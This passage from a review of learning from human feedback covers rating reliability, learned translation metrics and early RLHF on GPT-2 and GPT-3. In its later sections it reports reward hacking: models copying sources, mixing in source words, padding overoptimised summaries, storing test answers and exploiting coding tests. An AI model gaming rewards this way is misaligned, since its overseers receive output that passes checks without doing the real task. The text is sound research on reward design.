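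Training for the lower five rows of the table includes maximum likelihood on eBay's old translations. The rows without a query reward add BLEU against those translations as a second objective.

| Training | BLEU | Query words used in the title |
|---|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Star ratings as reward | 28.19 | not given |
| Rated titles, five stars only | 34.35 | not given |
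| Rated titles, random subset of equal size | 34.16 | not given |
| All rated titles, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 62.9% |
| All clicked titles, ignoring the queries | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Clicked titles, with the query reward | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Of the feedback signals, only the search signal improved translation, but most of the overall gain came from imitating the old translations. The starting system had not been trained on product titles, and this imitation raised its BLEU score by about six points without any feedback. Training on only the five-star titles did no better than training on all of them. On the clicked titles, the query reward added a small but statistically significant 0.13 BLEU points and raised the use of shoppers' words by about five percentage points.

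The query reward probably helped because it identified particular words and came from people who needed those words to find something, whereas a star rating gave one vague number for the whole title. The query reward was still a poor definition of a good translation. The researchers kept the likelihood term because the translator would otherwise have learned to write only query words.

### Five-point ratings and pairwise choices

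If the problem at eBay was unreliable ratings, collecting them more carefully might solve it. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of asking people to judge translations. They translated German talks into English with a general translation system and with one adapted to talks, then chose 400 pairs of translations that differed clearly in quality, measured by overlap with a reference translation, but little in length. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations separately from 1 to 5. Another 14 saw them in pairs and chose the better one or stated no preference. All were fluent in both languages, and none saw a reference translation. A quarter of the pairs appeared twice, to test whether each rater was consistent.

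Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the second column, the researchers converted each rater's scores to standard deviations from that rater's mean. After this conversion, a student who scored three translations 3, 4 and 5 would agree completely with one who scored them 1, 2 and 3.

| Agreement | Five-point | Five-point, normalised | Pairwise |
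|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | not given | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Between raters, most disputed items removed | not given | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The evidence is thin for the claim in the study's abstract that normalised five-point ratings are the most reliable form. Normalising improved these ratings significantly, but agreement between raters was not significantly higher than for pairwise comparisons (0.28 against 0.24). Pairwise raters were more consistent with themselves, but that difference was not significant either. The finding that comparisons had no clear advantage is better supported, although the researchers had picked pairs that should have been easy to tell apart. Students found choosing slightly easier than rating (5.7 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale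 of ease). They had trouble choosing when both translations were bad in similar ways, and when using the five-point scale they struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other.

### Training on 800 rated translations

Kreutzer and colleagues next fitted a reward estimator, a network that reads a German sentence and its translation and outputs a score r. For five-point ratings, training minimised the squared difference between r and the normalised average rating. For pairs it used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer translation 1 to translation 2 is

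P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If r₁ is one point higher than r₂, P is 0.73. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the shares of raters who chose each translation.

Because 800 translations are very few, the researchers added 90,000 others from a general collection, scored by BLEU, and drew four fifths of the training batches from them. They then tested the estimators on 1,314 new translations by correlating the estimated scores with the number of edits separating each translation from a reference. Both correlations were weak, at −0.22 for the estimator trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on pairs. They are negative because more edits mean a worse translation.

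Part of the gap may come from the form of the data. The 800 ratings became only 400 comparisons, each between two translations of the same sentence. Adding the same amount to r₁ and r₂ also leaves P unchanged, so the comparisons don't show whether translations of one sentence are better than translations of another. The test ranked translations of different sentences, and the training that followed did the same in effect, because its baseline was a running average over sentences.

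The researchers used these rewards to adapt the general translator to talks.

| Reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| The human ratings of the 800 translations, used directly | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on pairwise choices | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on five-point ratings | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on BLEU scores of the 800 translations | 28.2 |
| GLEU against the reference, for every new translation | 32.5 |

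Training directly on the ratings can only make those 800 translations more or less likely. An estimator trained on the ratings can score any number of new translations, and using one more than doubled the gain. Human ratings worked almost as well as error-free BLEU scores for the same translations, so the small number of ratings seems to have limited the gain more than their noise did. Maximum-likelihood training on reference translations of the talks gained about 7 points.

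Sharpened probabilities alone probably do not explain the gain of 1.1 points, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer later found that a constant reward brought no improvement on unfamiliar text. But the results do not include an estimator trained only on the 90,000 BLEU-scored translations, so some of the improvement credited to the human ratings may have come from those translations. As in the eBay study, the final test measured overlap with reference translations, not readers' opinions.

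### OpenAI's case for comparisons

A year later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI instead chose comparisons over absolute ratings, asking labellers to pick the best of four texts. They reported in a footnote that people in their early experiments found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and that comparisons had been "almost as useful" on synthetic tasks. The footnote gives no figures, so it is much weaker evidence than the 2018 study, but both findings can be right.

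One difference is that OpenAI's remark concerns fine-grained numbers, while the students had five levels. Nguyen and colleagues had cited earlier research suggesting that too fine a scale can demotivate raters without improving their ratings. Normalising also mattered in the 2018 study, and it requires each rater to score enough texts to show how they tend to score. A company that spreads the work over many labellers may not have enough ratings from each one.

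Raters can check a translation against the original, so a rating of 5 has a fairly stable meaning. It is less obvious what a 5 would mean for a cheerful continuation of a story. OpenAI's four texts also came from the same model and were often alike. Raters would tend to give two similar texts the same mark out of five, whereas a forced choice can still reveal a slight preference.

Agreement on choices was not high at OpenAI either. The researchers picked the same text as each other about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38 per cent of story continuations judged for positive sentiment and 46 per cent of summaries. Corrected for chance with the kappa formula from PARADISE, these figures become roughly 0.47, 0.17 and 0.28. The students' 0.24 for pairwise choices was in the same range, although the measures and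 tasks differ.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticized OpenAI's work for promoting pairwise preferences without evaluating their reliability. This criticism is too strong, given the agreement figures, but nobody at OpenAI had published a test comparing pairwise choices with ratings. The two methods may measure different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings and rankings of the same chatbot answers and found that they sometimes contradicted each other, partly because people cared about different qualities in the two tasks.

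### Translation metrics fitted to ratings

Translation researchers did not have to collect ratings for every new system, because WMT, an annual translation contest, had years of human judgements on file. In 2020, Rei and colleagues introduced COMET, a network trained to predict these judgements. As *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes it, COMET uses a multilingual language model to convert the original sentence, the translation and a reference translation into lists of numbers, and predicts the human score from these. Some of the judgements are ratings on a continuous scale, and others come from annotators who mark individual errors. COMET's scores have agreed with people's more closely than BLEU's across many languages and subjects. Variants such as COMET-QE and CometKiwi do not need a reference, so they can score a translation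 of any sentence.

Such a metric is a reward estimator like the one from 2018, but trained on far more ratings. It also resembles the reward models used to train chatbots. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi on a task designed for reward models: identifying which of two translations people had rated higher. CometKiwi did about as well as the two best reward models on German and better than both on Chinese, although it was older and much smaller.

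Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, compared several uses for these metrics. One was as a reward in training. The others apply a metric after training, when the translator has produced a number of candidates, 100 in their experiments. Reranking picks the candidate with the highest score from a reference-free metric. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference and lets the candidates serve as references for one another:

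chosen translation = the y with the highest (1/N) Σⱼ u(yⱼ, y)

Here u is the metric and the sum runs over all N candidates. If most candidates have the same meaning, MBR tends to pick one of them. With 100 candidates, MBR needs about 10,000 comparisons, while reranking needs 100 scores.

Ramos and colleagues reported that COMET and COMET-QE were better rewards than BLEU, and that training on them raised both word-overlap and learned scores, which MBR did not. The gain in overlap scores is encouraging because those scores were not the reward. However, all their tests used automatic metrics, many of which are closely related.

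### How much a metric flatters its own choices

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when the same metric both selects translations and scores them. The researchers used a translation model to generate 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, then chose among them by MBR with different metrics. BLEURT is another metric trained on human ratings, and chrF counts matching runs of characters.

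| Choice of translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 | 38.91 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 44.34 | 42.99 |

Each learned metric gave higher scores to the translations it was used to choose. Under a published conversion, COMET's lead of 1.16 points would mean that people prefer the new translations more than 90 per cent of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warned that this was probably an overestimate. BLEU fell by about four points, which may not mean the translations were worse, because good paraphrases also lower BLEU. But in their sentence-level analysis, COMET rose while chrF fell in about a third of sentences, and sentences with no change in chrF still gained almost 2 points of COMET on average.

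In the 2024 WMT contest, one system used COMET to choose its translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not. The researchers compared individual translations for English–Chinese and found that COMET's scores for this system were distorted relative to the human scores, much as they had been relative to chrF.

Selecting with one metric and evaluating with another, the usual precaution, did not help here. The researchers scored each metric from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced human rankings of pairs that included the COMET-selected system, and how confident it should be in those rankings. COMET itself scored 0.828, and three other learned metrics scored between 0.820 and 0.822. These three used similar networks trained on similar ratings, so they probably shared COMET's weaknesses. chrF, which has different weaknesses, scored only 0.596. The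 researchers' remedy was to predict the score COMET would have given from the scores of other metrics, using translations that COMET had not selected. This also scored 0.828 overall, and did slightly better than COMET among the best systems (0.685 against 0.678).

### Copies, wrong languages and padding

Training a translator on a metric can make a rare failure common, whereas selection can only pick from what the translator already writes. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used GRPO to train language models on MetricX, a learned metric that runs from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. They needed a metric that works without references because they wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations.

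MetricX missed gross errors. For an English sentence about gymnastics that was meant to be translated into Chinese, it gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes being free to concentrate on training got −2.05, the best score of the three. In some language directions, models trained on such a metric ended up repeating the source sentence. A likely reason is that the human ratings used to train these metrics were of output from systems that at least attempted a translation, so the training data contained few copied sentences with low ratings.

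Liu and colleagues patched the reward with two further models. If a language identifier finds the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise it is

reward = MetricX + 20 × word alignment

where word alignment measures how many words on each side have a counterpart on the other, so that both omissions and additions lower it. This patch opened a new hole. A word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself, and in early trials the models could earn reward by mixing source words into their translations. The language identifier often missed this, so the researchers added a program to detect the mixed passages and remove them before scoring.

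With the full reward, an open model with 8 billion parameters improved its average BLEU over 1,414 language directions from 17.27 to 19.49. Its average score from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with access to a reference translation, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. These gains are better evidence than the rise in MetricX because neither score was part of the reward. Maximum-likelihood training on the model's own translations that scored best under the same patched reward had already reached a BLEU of 18.82.

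## The first language models tuned by RLHF

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined several of the earlier techniques in one system. They started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters trained to predict the next word on a large collection of web pages. People chose between its outputs, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning tuned GPT-2 to raise the score the reward model gave its outputs. The researchers took the KL penalty from the melody and chat experiments, and the use of human comparisons from work on robots and video games. They also cited the systems trained on BLEU and ROUGE and the translation systems trained on real and simulated ratings.

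Starting from a pretrained model was new. Most earlier generators had been trained on examples of a single task, whereas GPT-2 could already continue almost any text fluently. The reward model also started as a copy of GPT-2, so it didn't have to learn English from the human choices.

### Comparing video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily define in a formula. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned to assign rewards that explained these choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which researchers applied to pairs of translations a year later. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

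They also tested whether comparisons were better training data than scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on exact scores, but on Atari games neither was consistently better. A program supplied both kinds of feedback, so the experiment didn't test how reliably people provide either kind.

The reward model needed new comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only that part of the goal from the early clips.

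### From choices to a reward model

Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four texts at a time instead of two, because reading the prompt took up much of the effort. If b is the text the labeller picked, the reward model trains to lower

loss = −log( exp(r_b) / Σ exp(rᵢ) )

where the sum runs over all four texts. Suppose the reward model gives them 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. It then predicts that the labeller will pick the text with the highest reward 43 per cent of the time, and the loss is 0.85 if that happens. If the labeller picks one of the texts with a reward of 0, the loss is 1.85, and training raises that text's reward relative to the others. With only two texts, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

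In an earlier version of the project, labellers rated the model's output from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the output changed. When most ratings were 7 or 8, careless labellers could also pass the quality checks with simple strategies.

The policy's reward was the reward model's score minus the KL penalty described earlier. For some tasks the program adjusted the size of the penalty, β, during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. β rose by up to 2 per cent at each step when the divergence was too high and fell when it was too low.

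The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a 2017 refinement of REINFORCE. PPO trains a value function that predicts the coming reward at each word and serves as the baseline. PPO also clips its updates. GRPO later kept the clipping but dropped the value function.

Each training run used two million sampled texts. With 5,000 human choices, that is 400 texts per choice, which is practical only because the reward model scores the texts.

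### Story continuations from 5,000 choices

In the first two tasks, GPT-2 continued excerpts from novels. Labellers picked the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The table shows the share of 1,024 excerpts on which a majority of three labellers preferred the model tuned with 5,000 of these choices.

| Compared with | Positive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
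| Model before reward training | 88% | 86% |
| Model rewarded by a product-review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Model tuned with 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| 5,000 choices, collected throughout training | 50% | 48% |

The gains over the original model were large, and quadrupling the number of choices brought little or no further benefit. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that style needs little data because language models already learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. The review classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, so its weaker result shows the value of both human judgement and choices made on the right kind of text.

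To see what the KL penalty contributed, the researchers trained a model without it, using the review classifier as the reward instead of human choices. For three prompts, all six published samples read "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive. Adding a bonus for variety produced more varied gibberish with about the same score.

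The penalty keeps text close to ordinary English whatever the reward favours. In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still kept the model close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the reversed reward favoured it, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

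### Summaries that copied

The same method gave more doubtful results for summarising news articles and posts from Reddit, a discussion website. The researchers collected 60,000 labeller choices for each dataset during training, so that the reward model could be updated on the policy's latest output. The table shows the share of texts on which labellers preferred this model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
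|---|---|---|
| Model before reward training | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained by maximum likelihood on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human reference summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The tuned model copied most of its sentences whole from the source text, 71 per cent for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Its copying was somewhat selective, and it usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "hello", but the untuned model skipped them too.

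Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each collection, and 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 8 and 19 for the maximum-likelihood model. Reward training that started from the maximum-likelihood model led to much less copying, but only 11 and 20 of the summaries were accurate, and labellers preferred the copying model by about three or four to one.

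The instructions penalised inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so a model that copied was following them. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this explained why labellers preferred copied sentences to human summaries so strongly. They suspected that some labellers had looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, and that the model had learned to copy as a result. The paper's appendix gives some support for this. Two labellers picked the same Reddit summary 46 per cent of the time, but a labeller and a researcher did so only 38 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The main text instead gives 46 per cent for labellers and researchers.

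On news, the labellers also had good reasons to prefer copied sentences. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI again found that labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human reference, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. In the 20 cases with the largest gaps, 13 references left out a key point and 10 included information that was not in the article. The experts in Fabbri and colleagues' study had also rated the opening sentences above the references.

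There is more reason to suspect a shortcut in the Reddit results. The people who wrote the posts also wrote the reference summaries, some of them as jokes, such as "Emma music gud yes very love magic", so beating these references is weak evidence of quality. But Ziegler's labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a post to the reference 97 per cent of the time, whereas simple copying did badly with Stiennon and colleagues' more carefully trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues had also filtered the posts and summaries, so the labellers' training may not explain the whole difference.

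The copying model may have exploited the habits of the labellers whose judgement defined its goal, whereas the systems trained on ROUGE had exploited a formula that ignored readability. The labellers who evaluated the model came from the same company as those who trained it, so exploiting their habits could improve the final result as well as the reward.

Florian Böhm and colleagues were working on the same problem at the same time. For *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, they fitted a reward to existing human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. The reward's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L. In the small test on Chen and Bansal's system mentioned earlier, raters preferred the summary from the version trained on this reward for 75 per cent of the articles and the one from the ROUGE-trained version for 15 per cent. The reward affected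 only which sentences the system selected, so this experiment could not show what happens when a policy can write anything that a learned reward favours.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected judgements, giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and gathering comparisons in large batches between rounds of training. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent).

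They applied the method to larger models from the GPT-3 family, starting from versions trained by maximum likelihood on Reddit summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a maximum-likelihood model ten times its size. A tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 70 per cent, or about 65 per cent after a correction for its longer summaries.

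To find out how far a policy can safely be optimised against a learned reward, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the references. At first, both the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's summaries and the labellers' actual preference rose. With further optimisation, the actual preference fell behind the prediction, and eventually summaries with higher predicted scores were worse.

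The published samples from the most extreme policy are obviously bad. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and continued with complaints about harm to his progress and a demand for a change of policy. Six of the eight published samples contain the word "stubbornly", and all eight contain "pls". Unlike the gibberish from GPT-2, they still mention the subject of each post, but they add complaints and failed compromises that were not in the posts.

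This policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the original. Spread over a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum length, that corresponds to making each chosen token about 180 times as probable as before. The final models, which produced usable summaries, had divergences of only 14 and 18, which correspond to factors of about 1.3 and 1.5. The reward model had not been trained on text like the extreme policy's.

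A second experiment compared the learned reward models with ROUGE. The program drew N summaries from a maximum-likelihood model and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N. Raising N, which went up to 2,048, optimizes the score more strongly without changing the model's weights. As N grew, the quality of summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than that of summaries chosen by the reward models. This happened even though ROUGE could compare each candidate with a human reference, which the reward models were not given.

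The reward model could detect differences that word overlap misses. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. ROUGE-2 can miss such a reversal. On pairs of summaries from models tuned on human feedback, ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The reward models matched them 62 per cent of the time.

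The reward model was more biased towards long summaries than people were. In one test, people made small edits to improve summaries. When the improved version was shorter, other people preferred it 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63 per cent of the time. A policy can exploit this bias by writing longer summaries, and the tuned models did write longer ones.

In these tests, learning the reward from people delayed metric gaming and allowed a larger real improvement first, but did not eliminate the gaming. The tests covered only one task and an early reward model, so they do not show how long the delay would be elsewhere. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

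New comparisons can extend the delay if they include the kind of text that the policy has started to write, as the Pong experiment suggested. About 12,000 of the comparisons used for the final reward model involved summaries from policies trained against the earlier version. If one of those policies exploited a flaw in that version, labellers could prefer other summaries, and the next reward model could learn from their choices. This works only if the labellers notice the flaw, so it would not correct a shortcut that they themselves used to judge summaries.

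### Checkable answers and incomplete tests

For mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid this problem by having a program check the result. Reinforcement learning with rewards from such checks (RLVR) has driven the recent progress of reasoning models, according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). In principle, a model cannot exploit a correct answer key. Researchers still need a control when scores rise, because some models also improved in the experiments with random rewards, which did not depend on whether their answers were correct.

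Tests of computer code are a less complete check than an answer key. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how a program can pass the tests and fail on inputs they leave out. Suppose the task is to sort any list of numbers, but the tests try only three lists. A program that stores those three sorted lists earns the full reward without sorting anything. Training then makes such solutions more likely. In a language-model experiment reported in the paper, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell.

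Impossible tasks show this behaviour most clearly, because an agent can pass their tests only by exploiting them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents given such tasks often exploited the tests.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures the damage from a faulty checker by taking tasks whose rules a program can check exactly and degrading the checker in seven ways. In every repeated run, training on one lenient version led to a lower true reward than training on the exact checker, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. Models exploited a second lenient checker, which had a different design, even more. The paper also cites evidence that models may tolerate random errors in a checker, and that an error rate does not predict the effect of systematic errors. Earlier experiments by Nguyen and colleagues with simulated translation ratings also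 suggested that models can tolerate random errors.

Many tasks have no exact checker, so developers sometimes use a language model as a judge to check answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weak judge and with a stronger one, using a separate reference panel to find criteria that the judge had wrongly credited. On medical questions with the weak judge, about 39 per cent of newly credited criteria were credited wrongly at the start of training, and the share later rose by about 25 percentage points. The pattern was the same for models of three sizes.

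With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 per cent on science questions, with no upward trend. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. These figures include only errors the reference panel could detect, so they would omit any the panel shared with the judge.
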